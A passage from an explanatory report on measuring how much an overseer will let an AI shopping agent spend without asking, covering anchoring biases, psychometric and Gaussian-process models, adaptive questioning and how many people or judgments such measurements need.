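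Students with higher numbers were willing to pay more. The 20% of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16. This gap of 1.8 doublings is far larger than the random error in any of the searches described so far. Yet the answers looked sensible, since more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of prices they might accept. People decide easily when a price is outside that range, but almost anything can sway their first choice within it, and they then keep their later choices consistent with that first one.

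A staircase or QUEST also opens with a yes-or-no question about a price the designer chose. If the overseer's range runs from 20 to 200 dollars, a first question about 150 dollars could lead to a higher measured limit than one about 25, even if both sessions produce a clean curve. Asking more questions may not remove the first one's influence. In a second experiment, 132 people, most of them students, stated the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. Over nine rounds, those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for an average of 60 cents, compared with 40 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents. The researchers report that experience with the noise did not reduce the effect.

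A designer can check whether the first price affects the answers by randomly assigning people different first prices. This requires more than one person, because each person has only one first question.

Stating a price for a keyboard is different from giving an agent permission to buy one, so the effect may be smaller for spending limits. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe a middle position, held by most researchers, that people construct preferences mainly when they are new to something. Somebody who has managed a household budget for years may bring a real limit to the session, but somebody who has never let software spend money may not. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, present three studies in which some people had no prior sense even of whether an experience was good or bad, despite having tried a sample.

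### Checking a measured boundary

The easiest way for a designer to check the 64 dollar figure is to repeat the measurement on another day. But agreement between sessions is weak evidence that the figure is right, because an overseer can remember an arbitrary first answer and stick to it.

Predicting new judgments is a harder test if the designer picks the right cases. Suppose the designer predicts the overseer's answers at all eleven prices from 1 to 1,024 dollars. With the correct boundary, 93% of the predictions will be right, and a boundary of 90 dollars will give the same predictions. Even with a boundary of 181 dollars, 86% will be right, because the answers at most prices are easy to predict.

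New judgments of purchases at the estimated boundary are much more informative. If the true boundary is 45 dollars rather than the estimated 64, the overseer will reject 73% of 64-dollar purchases instead of 50%, and about 19 new judgments are enough to detect the difference at two standard errors. Ideally these would be real decisions made while the agent is working, because a new survey might only repeat the biases of the old one.

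The designer could also compare the boundary with a rule the overseer has written. Yan's study shows that this is difficult. Before the simulated day began, all participants considered two examples in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They said whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never do it. Then 35 of them set one standing rule per category, choosing from the same three options.

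Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule can neither confirm nor contradict a 64-dollar boundary, so four-fifths of the rules would be useless as a check. In 66 of the 140 cases, the person had answered the category's two examples differently, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. This is reasonable, since the examples in a category could differ in important ways. In the spending category, one was a small fee needed for a task and the other was an extra that nobody had requested. But coarse categories don't explain everything, because in 22 cases the person had answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, and only 11 of those became the matching rule.

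People's earlier answers were also a poor guide to what they later approved. Under "ask" rules, the assistant sought permission for 56 unrequested actions where the person had answered "never" to a matching example. People approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details. Others may have misread the examples, which were about whether the assistant should act "on its own", and meant only that it should check with them first. The actions were also simulated, so a wrong approval had no real consequences.

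The procedure may have affected what people accepted. Those who had written rules approved the 12-dollar insurance in 19 of 31 requests (61%), compared with 35% of those who decided on every action. The other four rule-writers never saw the request because their spending rules had already settled it. If all four had seen it and refused, the approval rate would still have been 54%. The groups are small, but rule-writers who saw a request also approved each of the other six unrequested actions more often. Yan could not determine why, but a boundary measured under one permission system may not hold under another.

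When a rule and a set of judgments disagree, neither is obviously the better guide. A "never" rule may express a firm principle, or the person may have overlooked a purchase they would want. An approval may reflect a good reason or just habit. Yan suggests showing people typical actions that a rule would affect before they choose it. A designer could do this with a measured boundary by presenting "buy without asking up to 30 dollars" as a draft rule, with examples just above and below the limit. If an overseer understands the consequences and still agrees, that is better evidence than another round of yes-or-no answers. But the draft is also a suggestion, like the arbitrary prices in the keyboard experiment. To measure its influence, the designer could show some people a limit of 15 dollars and others 60, and compare how many in each group ask to change it.

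## How many judgments are needed when many features matter?

A 64-dollar limit applies to one kind of purchase. The overseer may allow more if the shop accepts returns and less if the purchase affects somebody else, so the designer needs a limit for every combination of these features. The number of extra judgments depends mostly on what the designer assumes about how the features combine. Figures without a named source are calculations, most of them for the purchasing example.

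### From one limit to a surface

Suppose 64 dollars is the limit for a non-refundable purchase that affects only the overseer. The option of a refund raises the limit by one doubling. An effect on someone else, such as a flatmate, lowers it by two. Let r be 1 for refundable purchases and h be 1 for purchases that affect someone else, and let both be 0 otherwise. The limit, in doublings above 1 dollar, is then

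a = 6 + r − 2h

This gives four limits: 64 dollars for purchases that are neither refundable nor affect the flatmate, 128 for those that are only refundable, 16 for those that only affect the flatmate, and 32 for those that do both. If r is instead the share of the price that the shop would refund, and h the number of other people affected, the limits form a sloping surface. The overseer accepts most purchases priced below this surface and rejects most of those above.

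This boundary is linear, so each new feature adds only one unknown weight. But features can also interact. If the agent has already given away a flatmate's old sofa, a refund does little for the flatmate, so the fourth limit might be 16 dollars instead of 32. The formula then needs another term, r·h, with its own weight. With k features besides price, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs that could each need such a term.

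If the designer knows the spread s and asks every question on the surface, the best arrangement of n questions gives every combination of features a standard error of at most 2s·√(p/n), where p is the number of unknown numbers in the formula for the limit. The designer therefore needs p times as many judgments as for a single limit to reach the same standard error. The table uses a spread of 0.5 and a standard error of a quarter of a doubling, which took 16 judgments on a single scale.

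| Features besides price | Linear formula | Linear plus all pairs | No formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 48 | 64 | 256 |
| 5 | 96 | 256 | 16,384 |
| 7 | 128 | 464 | 262,144 |

The last column is for a surface that can take any smooth shape, with a limit that moves by up to two doublings across each feature's range. The designer cuts each range into four slices, so that the limit moves by at most half a doubling within a slice, and measures a separate limit for each of the 4^k combinations. A flatter surface would need fewer slices, but the total number of judgments would still grow exponentially with the number of features.

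Five extra features is a reasonable number. Eriksson and colleagues used five qualities, not including price, to predict how acceptable people find different uses of AI. An overseer might be willing to make 96 judgments over a few sessions, but probably not 256.

### What a wrong formula costs

A simple formula saves judgments only if it is roughly true. Suppose the designer assumes a linear boundary for the overseer for whom a refund makes no difference when the flatmate is affected. The true limits are 64, 128, 16 and 16 dollars. With questions divided equally among the four kinds of purchase, the best linear fit gives 76, 108, 13 and 19 dollars. Each is wrong by a quarter of a doubling, and more judgments won't correct this. The designer could reasonably ignore the error with 48 judgments, because it is no larger than the random error, but with 480 it would be the main source of error.

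Leaving out a feature does more harm. Suppose half the purchases affect the flatmate, but the designer ignores this. The true limits for non-refundable purchases are 64 and 16 dollars, but the designer finds a single limit of 32, which is half the true limit for one kind of purchase and twice the true limit for the other. The error is hard to detect from the fitted curve. The overseer appears to reject 50% of purchases at 32 dollars and 74% at 64, so the spread looks almost twice as wide as it is. The designer could easily attribute that to an indecisive overseer or to a boundary that drifted during the session.

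### A bound for adaptive questions

The table assumes that every limit has to be equally precise. An agent can manage with less, because it only needs to know which side of the boundary each purchase falls on. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) works out how many answers this takes. The paper covers people comparing pairs of AI responses, but the same mathematics applies to yes-or-no judgments if one feature is a constant that stands for the basic limit.

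The designer has a fixed list of cases. Each case z has a score, which is the weighted sum of its features, and the overseer's answers follow a logistic curve of that score. A score of zero lies on the boundary. The aim is to put every case on the correct side with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The difficulty of the task is

ρ* = min over λ of [ max over z of V(z, λ) / score(z)² ]

Here λ is the way the designer divides the questions among the cases, and V(z, λ) is the variance, per question asked, of the estimated score of case z. A case needs more answers if its score is hard to estimate or close to zero, and the case that needs the most sets the total. Zhao and Jun prove that their algorithm needs a number of answers proportional to ρ*, apart from logarithmic factors and some initial answers. They also prove a lower bound for any method that works on all such problems. If every score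 lies between −4 and 4, or two doublings either side of the boundary in the purchasing example, ρ* is at most about seven times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- A weighted sum of the listed features really does describe the overseer's decisions.
- The weights stay fixed, and the answers follow the assumed curve.
- No case lies exactly on the boundary.
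- The designer knows in advance how flat the response curve gets among the cases.

It is also useless for planning a session, because the algorithm's warm-up phase alone would take more than 200,000 judgments for three unknown weights, 40 cases and a 5% chance of error. At the end, the algorithm repeats all the questions from its main phase, because the proof only covers questions that the designer fixed without looking at the answers.

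Zhao and Jun's comparison between two simpler rules is more helpful. Their example has d cases, each testing a different weight. All but one have a score of 1, at which the overseer rejects 73% of the time, and the last has a small score, ε. A common rule is to ask about the case with the most uncertain score, which takes on the order of d/ε² answers. Their greedy rule is to ask about the case whose confidence interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero, which takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With eight cases and ε = 0.2, these come to 200 and 33, ignoring constants and logarithms. The greedy rule needs fewer answers because it drops a case once the sign of its score is clear, even if the score is still imprecise.

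### Level-set estimation

If the designer doesn't want to commit to a formula, the main alternative is level-set estimation, which searches for the region where an unknown function is above or below a chosen value. It usually relies on a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) adapted the approach to yes-or-no answers for experiments on perception. It would work like this for purchases.

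1. **Prior.** Every possible purchase has an unknown score, f. Before the first answer, the program treats the scores of any set of purchases as jointly normal, with a high correlation between similar purchases and a low one between dissimilar ones. The designer thereby assumes that the surface is smooth but not that it has any particular shape.
2. **Likelihood.** The overseer rejects a purchase with probability Φ(f), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shape much like the logistic. A score of zero means a 50% chance of rejection.
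3. **Update.** Each answer shifts the score of that purchase and of others like it. There is no exact formula for the result with yes-or-no answers, so the program approximates it with another joint normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ at each purchase. The probability that a purchase lies on the acceptable side is Φ(−μ/σ).
4. **Look-ahead.** For each candidate question, the program works out how those probabilities would change after an acceptance and after a rejection, and weights the two results by how likely each answer is. It asks the question with the greatest expected benefit, then returns to step 3.

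A judgment about one purchase also changes the estimates for others, especially similar ones. Suppose all scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the overseer rejects a purchase, the probability that it is unacceptable rises from 50% to 75%. The probability rises to 69% for a similar purchase whose score has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, and to 55% for a dissimilar one with a correlation of 0.2.

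The look-ahead step used to be too slow, because a program has to evaluate thousands of possible updates before each question. Letham and colleagues derived a formula that gives the updated probabilities in step 4 directly, and their program usually chose the next question in under a second.

They also found that it matters a great deal which benefits the program counts. A local rule counts only what an answer would reveal about the purchase in question, while a global rule adds up the effects on all purchases. In the example, a question about a typical purchase reduces the uncertainty about that purchase by 0.19 bits. If five other purchases each have a correlation of 0.8 with it, the total reduction across all six is 0.73 bits. A question about an extreme purchase with a standard deviation of 2 and no close neighbours reduces uncertainty by 0.40 bits. The local rule would therefore choose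 the extreme purchase, and the global rule would choose the typical one.

Letham and colleagues compared these rules on simulated problems with two, six and eight features, repeating each run 280 times. Their baseline was quasi-random questioning, which spreads questions evenly over the space regardless of the answers. With two features, all the adaptive rules that targeted the threshold clearly beat the baseline. With six and eight, one local rule did substantially worse than the baseline. On the six-feature problem, it put 99% of its questions near the edges of the space, compared with 47% for the baseline. With eight features, the other local rule and an older rule without look-ahead did no better than the baseline. Two global rules did best when there were many features.

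Their realistic test used a vision task in which a moving pattern varied in eight ways, including contrast, size and position on the screen. Traditional methods can't handle more than three or four features at once. One of the researchers gave 1,000 answers to quasi-random patterns. The team fitted a six-feature model to these answers, then used it to simulate more answers and compare the rules. The global rules again did best. But no person answered questions chosen by the rules, so the test doesn't show how people react to an adaptive sequence.

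### Keeping the S-curve for price

A plain Gaussian process can waste judgments on implausible patterns, such as an overseer who accepts 50 dollars, rejects 60 and accepts 70. *A Semi-parametric Model for Decision Making in High-Dimensional Sensory Discrimination Tasks* (Keeley, Letham and colleagues, 2023) rules these out by combining Gaussian processes with an ordinary psychometric function. The answers must follow the psychometric function along one scale, such as price. The function's position and slope vary smoothly with the other features, each modeled by its own Gaussian process. The model can therefore estimate a limit and a spread for refundable purchases that affect two people, even if the designer never asked about that combination.

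On simulated problems with two and eight features, this model needed much less data than earlier Gaussian-process models to predict answers well. Keeley and colleagues also tested it on existing data from five people doing visual tasks. One person had given 3,000 answers, and the others had given roughly 200 to 500 each. For all five, some version of the model predicted unseen answers best, although the best S-curve differed from person to person.

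The improvement came more from the model than from the choice of questions. In the eight-feature simulation, quasi-random questions often matched or beat every adaptive rule that Keeley and colleagues tested. The adaptive rules that targeted the threshold were most useful early on. Keeley and colleagues expect that a more flexible model would match or overtake their semi-parametric one with enough data. A more flexible model would also be safer for goods like phone chargers, which an overseer may reject for being too cheap, because the semi-parametric model assumes that rejections only become more common as the price rises.

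### Adaptive questions under moral uncertainty

Adaptive methods choose each question based on earlier answers, so misleading answers can lead to poor questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the kidney studies, examined this problem using simulated people, 50 for each set-up. Each simulated person chose between two patients by adding up weighted features. Patients had 3 to 15 features, scored from 1 to 10, and each simulated person answered 5 to 50 comparisons. The researchers fitted a linear model to the answers and checked how many of 1,000 new choices it predicted.

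They tested two adaptive methods against picking pairs at random. At each step, both methods choose from 1,000 random pairs. The version-space method picks the pair that is hardest to decide under the current model, while the Bayesian method picks the pair whose answer should give the most information about the weights. When preferences were stable, noise-free and linear, both methods beat random picking in every set-up. The researchers then broke these assumptions one at a time.

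| What goes wrong | Bayesian method compared with random pairs |
|---|---|
| Person drops to their top four features | Better in every set-up |
| Person drops to their top feature at question 10, five features | Overtakes within 10 questions |
| Person drops to their top feature at question 20 or 30, ten features | Same or worse for all remaining questions |
| Person switches to unrelated weights, five features | Overtakes within 20 questions |
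| Person switches to unrelated weights, ten features | Same or worse |
| Person follows if-then rules, few features | Same or worse |
| Person follows if-then rules, many features | Slightly better after 30 questions |
| A few features interact | Can be better after 30 questions |
| Model lacks many of the person's features | Little or no advantage |
| Noise added to each decision | Better, even with a lot of noise |
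| Weights vary randomly from question to question | About the same for almost any amount of noise |

The version-space method recovered more slowly from changes of preference and lost its advantage when decisions were very noisy. After a change, models built from adaptive questions and from random pairs both still include answers that no longer apply, but an adaptive method also uses those answers to choose new questions. With ten features and a late change, 50 questions were too few to recover. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving old answers less weight, which also helps when the boundary drifts, but the designer must first suspect a change.

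The two kinds of noise represent different explanations for why people contradict themselves. In the first, a person has fixed weights but wavers when two patients' totals are close. With two standard deviations of this noise on the simulation's scale, the Bayesian method was ahead after as few as 20 questions. In the second, the weights themselves vary, so the person may waver even when one patient looks much better on the usual weights. No method learned the weights well once this noise had a standard deviation above 1.

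Part of the contrast, however, comes from the sizes chosen for the two kinds of noise. With five features, noise of size 2 in the decisions would reverse about 12% of answers to random pairs, while noise of size 1 in the weights would reverse about 21%. The simulations therefore don't show that variable weights do more damage than the same number of reversals from other causes.

The case for adaptive questions depends on which account fits real people better. In the kidney studies, people mostly changed their answers on pairs they found close, which looks like the first kind of noise and favours adaptive questions. Some people probably changed their weights too, which weakens that case. The 2024 simulations had no human participants, and their questions were comparisons, which can't locate a boundary.

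A designer can guard against the failures in the table by adding some randomly chosen purchases to an adaptive session. If the formula is missing something, it will predict the answers to these purchases poorly. A purchase at a random price provides less than a fifth as much information about the boundary as one placed on it, so a 48-question search with 12 random purchases added needs almost 12 more judgments to locate the boundary equally well. With two or three features, the extra judgments may still be worthwhile, since the alternative is to trust the formula without checking it.

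### Asking how sure people are

Another way to reduce the number of judgments is to collect more information with each one. Wu, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes*, combined choices with confidence ratings. Their model uses the same underlying score to predict both: a person is likely to choose the option with the higher score, and to be more confident when the difference is larger. The program learns from the data where each person's ratings divide the scale.

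They tested this on existing data from five people who each touched 50 pairs of 3D-printed surfaces, said which felt rougher, and rated their confidence from one to nine. After the model trained on 20 of the pairs, using the ratings improved its predictions on the other 30 for four of the five people. The fifth had given the top rating 48% of the time and a rating of at least seven 84% of the time, which left the model little to learn from the ratings. In a second test, one of the researchers made 472 choices between videos of walking robots, with confidence ratings from one to three, and the ratings again improved the predictions.

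Suppose the overseer in the purchasing example answers from a momentary impression of how far the price is from the limit, and a rating reveals that impression exactly. At the boundary, a rating would then give a third more information than a yes-or-no answer, so 12 ratings would be as informative as 16 yes-or-no answers. At 16 or 256 dollars, a rating would give 19 times as much information as a yes-or-no answer. Real ratings are cruder, so the gains must be smaller. But the pattern suggests that ratings are most useful when the designer doesn't yet know where the boundary is, or when several features make it hard to place questions on it.

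Wu and colleagues make a similar recommendation for a different reason. Ratings take time and effort, so they suggest collecting ratings only early in a session, when the model is most uncertain. They also suggest a calibration stage for people who use the scale badly. If an overseer claims to be certain about everything, the ratings add no information and make each judgment a few seconds longer.

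### What other people's answers are worth

If the designer has already measured many other overseers, those overseers' weights can serve as a prior for the next one. The more people agree, the more judgments this saves. Suppose people's overall limits differ with a standard deviation of one doubling, and there are seven other features. A linear boundary would take 128 judgments without a prior. If people's views on how far each feature should move the limit differ by 0.2 doublings, the prior reduces this to 56. If they differ by a full doubling, it reduces the total only to 124.

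Other people's answers are therefore a poor guide to how much a stranger will let an agent spend, but they could be a good guide to how much a refund matters to them, if people agree about refunds. There seem to be no published figures on how much people's weights vary for AI purchases.

The designer can also add knowledge that needs no survey. In a study of virtual-reality headsets, Wu and colleagues set up their model to assume that people can't detect a distortion of zero and nearly always detect the largest one. They tested it on a simulated observer built from 900 real answers about three kinds of distortion. Supplying this knowledge at 21 points helped the model find the boundary faster than adding made-up yes-or-no answers at the same points. In preliminary tests, very strict constraints didn't necessarily help, because they made the model slow to learn from new answers.

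For purchases, the designer might tell the model that the overseer will accept a refundable 1-dollar item and reject a non-refundable 1,024-dollar item that affects the whole household. Both are assumptions about the overseer's values, even if they look safe, whereas it is a fact that nobody can see a distortion of zero. It seems better to check these assumptions with two judgments.

### Priors from language models

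A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people like, so it could supply a prior without any survey. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, found that such priors can't be used as they are, because the models they tested were far too confident in a few possibilities and often proposed answers that contradicted what the user had already said.

Their method prompts a language model for a varied batch of hypotheses, discards those that conflict with earlier answers, and treats the rest as equally likely. It then picks the question expected to give the most information, much as the psi method does. In a game of 20 Questions about animals, GPT-4o succeeded 45% of the time when it made up its own questions and 93% of the time with this method. Success fell to 25% when the researchers left out the filtering and used the model's own probabilities for the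 hypotheses. This suggests that using a language model's prior without checking it against the answers can be worse than using no prior.

The researchers also tried the method on film tastes, with five multiple-choice questions for each of 200 simulated users, and it led to better recommendations. One variant picked the questions whose answers were hardest to predict, and it did no better than letting the language model choose questions freely. An answer can be hard to predict because the question is vague or the person has no view, and then it reveals little. Likewise, an agent would learn little by asking about purchases on which this overseer always wavers. Language models simulated the users in all these tests, so nobody knows how far the gains carry over to people.

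### Letting people explain

An overseer could also say, "I don't mind what you spend as long as I can send it back." That sentence describes how price and refunds combine, which would take dozens of yes-or-no judgments to establish. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for choosing investments that uses statements like this. A language model scores each statement on every dimension the system tracks, such as tolerance of risk, and the system uses the scores as evidence, along with the answers to ordinary questions. The system's prior comes from a national survey of investors.

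The system can also store rules. A soft rule counts against options that break it, and a hard rule excludes them. A hard rule would suit an overseer who never wants the agent to lie to a seller, whatever the price. A weighted sum can express that only with an enormous weight, and a search by price would never find a boundary.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the system only on simulated investors. It gave better recommendations than its rivals in the first few exchanges, but mixing different kinds of questions made the later results less stable. Statements are also riskier than yes-or-no answers because the language model can shift several weights at once if it misreads one sentence. The designer could guard against this by following each statement with two or three judgments on purchases where the statement should make a difference.

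### How few questions personalisation takes

Some recent methods adapt an AI system to one person with far fewer questions than the tables above suggest. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents one called UserAlign. A generative model first produces a pool of 20 texts or 40 images. The user then compares pairs, and after each answer UserAlign rules out every set of weights inconsistent with that answer. It stops when no other item in the pool could be much better than the current favourite.

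In tests with simulated users, UserAlign did better than randomly chosen comparisons in every domain. Pădurean and colleagues then recruited 960 people online. Half played a character described to them, and half followed their own taste. The table shows how often people preferred the final choice to the generative model's standard response.

| Task | Item picked at random | Random comparisons | UserAlign |
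|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice, as a character, 10 comparisons | 44% | 78% | 89% |
| Food advice, own taste, 10 comparisons | 44% | 77% | 86% |
| Images, as a character, 20 comparisons | 47% | 82% | 90% |
| Images, own taste, 20 comparisons | 42% | 79% | 82% |

Asking people to make comparisons, even random ones, produced most of the improvement. When people followed their own taste, UserAlign beat random comparisons by 9 points for food and 3 for images, but each lead had a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could explain both. The lead was somewhat clearer when people played a character, whose taste is probably more consistent than a real person's.

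UserAlign needs so few questions partly because it assumes every answer is correct. A version without this assumption needed many more questions in the simulations. The assumption makes UserAlign similar to the binary search for a perfectly consistent overseer, and it means that a single wrong answer can permanently rule out the right weights. Pădurean and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for short sessions in which people know what they want.

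The task is also easier than finding a boundary. Picking one item out of 20 takes 4.3 bits of information, and the second-best recipe is usually fine too. An agent might learn which toaster somebody likes best from ten comparisons, but it would not learn from them whether it has permission to buy one.

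## How many people have to be asked?

So far, each limit has belonged to one overseer. But a company that sells a shopping agent also needs a default limit for customers it has never questioned, and flatmates who share an account need one limit for all of them. Finding a group's boundary takes a different mix of people and questions from finding one person's. As before, figures without a named source are calculations, mostly for the purchasing example.

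### More people or more questions each

Suppose the designer questions N people, chosen at random from the customers, and averages their boundaries. That average can be wrong for two reasons. Customers differ, so another sample would have given another average. Each person's measured boundary also has its own random error, which after m judgments is at best 2s/√m, as for a single overseer. Let τ now stand for the standard deviation of boundaries between people, where earlier it stood for variation between days. The two variances add, and averaging over N people divides the sum by N:

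standard error = √((τ² + 4s²/m) / N)

Asking each person for more judgments shrinks only the second term, while asking more people shrinks both. The table shows four ways to divide 1,600 judgments, with τ = 1.5 and s = 0.5.

| People | Judgments each | Standard error of the group average (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.08 |

The value of τ is invented but probably not too high. If limits follow a bell curve on the doubling scale, YouGov's figures for likely adopters imply a standard deviation of a little over 2 doublings.

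The formula underestimates the error when m is very small, because four judgments are barely enough to get near a person's boundary. But the conclusion would hold even if four judgments located each boundary only to within two doublings. In that case, 400 people would give a standard error of 0.13, still lower than 100 people with 16 judgments each. This is true only if the individual errors cancel out. If the first price raises everyone's answers, as the arbitrary prices did in the keyboard experiment, the average will be too high however many people take part.

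Finding and instructing people also costs money. If recruiting one person costs as much as c judgments, the cheapest number of judgments per person is

m = (2s/τ) · √c

With c = 36, that comes to four judgments each. If people agreed closely, with τ = 0.25, it would be 24 each, because we would learn less from asking someone new.

A precise group average is a poor guide to any one customer's limit. With τ = 1.5 and an average of 64 dollars, about a third of customers have limits below 23 dollars or above 181. For a particular customer, 16 of their own judgments are far more informative than thousands from other people, which serve at best as a prior. If the group is just five flatmates, the designer can question all of them. That eliminates sampling error, so the τ² term disappears, and 16 judgments from each flatmate give the group's average to within 0.11 doublings.

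### What one curve for everybody hides

Fitting a single curve to everyone's pooled answers gives the right midpoint in this example, but the wrong slope.

| Price | Rejections by a person with a $64 limit | Rejections in the pooled answers |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | 2% | 13% |
| $32 | 12% | 28% |
| $64 | 50% | 50% |
| $128 | 88% | 72% |
| $256 | 98% | 87% |

The pooled curve has a spread of about 1, so it is about half as steep as any individual's. Each person is fairly decisive, but they draw the line in different places. A designer could misread the pooled curve as showing that everyone has a limit of 64 dollars and is unsure about it.

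The pooled curve is still useful for estimating how likely a randomly chosen customer is to reject a purchase. If an overseer has a 64-dollar limit and minds an unwanted purchase ten times as much as being asked a question, the agent could spend up to about 30 dollars without asking. Under the same rule, it could spend only about 14 dollars for a customer it knows nothing about.

Pooling also makes the result look more certain than it is. If 100 people give 16 judgments each and the designer treats the 1,600 answers as independent, the standard error can appear to be as low as 0.05 doublings. The true standard error is at least 0.15, because one person's 16 answers all reflect how strict that person is.

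A hierarchical model avoids both mistakes. It gives each person their own logistic curve, centred on their own boundary aᵢ, and assumes that these boundaries come from a common distribution:

aᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Fitting this distribution and everyone's curves together gives separate estimates of the group average μ, the disagreement τ and the personal uncertainty s. The model also improves each person's estimate by pulling it towards the group average, more strongly when that person has given few answers. After m judgments, the weight on the person's own answers is τ²/(τ² + 4s²/m), which is 0.9 after four judgments and 0.97 after 16. If four judgments suggest a limit of 256 dollars and the group average is 64 dollars, the model's estimate is 223 dollars.

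To measure how far people differ, the designer needs several answers from each person. If 1,600 people answered one question each, the pooled curve could come from decisive people who disagree or from hesitant people who agree, and it would be very hard to tell which from the data. Spreading the judgments across as many people as possible therefore gives the best group average but almost no information about how far people differ.

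### How many raters safety studies use

Researchers who collect human ratings of AI safety face a similar choice between more raters and more items. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched more than a thousand papers for safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from, and found eight. The average number of raters per item ranged from one, in a dataset where people rated their own conversations with a chatbot, to 742, in a study of 66 harmful topics. Four of the others averaged between 18 and 32.

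In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) report that AI evaluations usually use three to five raters per item. To test whether that is enough, they simulated two AI models, one that answered exactly as the human raters would and one whose answers included some noise, and looked for the smallest number of ratings that reliably showed the difference. In each of the five sets of ratings they studied, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

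The best way to divide judgments between items and raters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Korn and Welty, two members of the same team, explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that more items help most when the target is the majority verdict, and more raters help most when it is the range of opinion. Their aim was to compare AI models, so the figure of 1,000 doesn't apply to spending limits. But for a designer who wants to know how many customers would object to a 64-dollar purchase, it is also more important to ask many people than to test many prices.

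Those simulations treated every rating as if it came from a different person, although real raters usually judge many items. The follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), kept each person's answers together. In one of its datasets, DICES, 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. On two of the eight measures, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100. In a dataset of social media comments, where the same raters judged batches of 20, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 on four measures.

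### How far raters agree

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of safe and unsafe requests and AI responses in 13 language settings, based on rules from AI regulations. Five AI models labelled each item, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. To check the labels, ten people judged whether each of 1,040 items broke a given rule. Their individual judgments matched the labels 81.6% of the time. Agreement was 88.1% for simple requests but 72.6% for responses, which the researchers had deliberately placed near the line between safe and unsafe.

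A majority vote among the ten raised agreement with the response labels to 82.7%. If the raters' errors had been independent and equally likely on every response, the vote should have raised it to about 89%. The shortfall suggests that the disagreements were concentrated on particular responses, where most raters disagreed with the label or the raters were evenly split. Adding raters would give a more precise estimate of the majority's view of those responses, but would not necessarily bring that view closer to the label.

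These people were applying a written rule, which should produce more agreement than asking them where they would draw the line themselves. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) covers judgments made with less guidance. In four collections of online comments rated for qualities such as hate speech or offensiveness, the raters were unanimous on between 0.5% and 36% of items. The collection with the lowest figure had about 32 raters per item, while the others had fewer than six. Larger panels are less likely to be unanimous, so these percentages partly reflect how many people rated each item.

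Agreement also depends on which cases people are asked about. Two people with limits of 16 and 256 dollars would give the same answer 64% of the time across the eleven prices from 1 to 1,024 dollars, because both accept the cheap purchases and reject the most expensive ones. At 64 dollars, they would agree only 4% of the time. Including more trivial purchases would raise their overall agreement without bringing their limits any closer.

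Experts don't always agree more than other people. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to messages about mental health. Their reliability coefficients were between 0.087 and 0.295, where 1 means perfect agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, the cases where a mistake could do the most damage. Some differences were consistent, with one psychiatrist's average score as much as 1.69 points above another's on a five-point scale. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another keeping the person engaged, and the third the person's cultural background.

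*CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement on a task that sounds similar. Ten experts each rated the same 4,000 AI responses to students, scoring how well each response recognised risks, showed empathy and suited the student. The reliability of the overall safety score was 0.87, and the average correlation between pairs of experts was 0.85. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why agreement was higher in this one. But a designer can't assume that three experts, or ten, will share a boundary just because they have similar training.

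### Does it help to know which group someone belongs to?

Safety ratings suggest that people of the same age or background don't have similar enough boundaries for a designer to measure a few members of each group and skip the rest. In the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity explained on average about 5% of the variation between raters. A rater's cultural zone, such as Latin America, explained about the same. If the same holds for purchases, knowing a customer's demographics would reduce τ only from 1.5 to about 1.46 doublings.

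Two studies of AI-generated images found that people in the same demographic group do not always agree with each other much more than with outsiders. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), Generation X raters agreed with each other slightly less than with people outside their group, with coefficients of 0.233 and 0.242. Black raters agreed with each other slightly more, at 0.257 compared with 0.230. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) divides agreement inside a group by agreement with outsiders. This ratio was 1.03 for Generation Z as a whole but 1.38 for its Black members, so a broad category can hide a smaller group whose members agree more closely.

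A small average effect can still matter for particular cases. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that a panel without enough cultural variety would wrongly label roughly 10% of items as safe. Adding people from the same background would not correct this. Likewise, if a paid panel's average limit is half a doubling above that of the agent's customers, the designer will estimate a limit of about 91 dollars instead of 64, and the standard error formula does not measure this kind of error.

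### Why a reliable average is not a shared boundary

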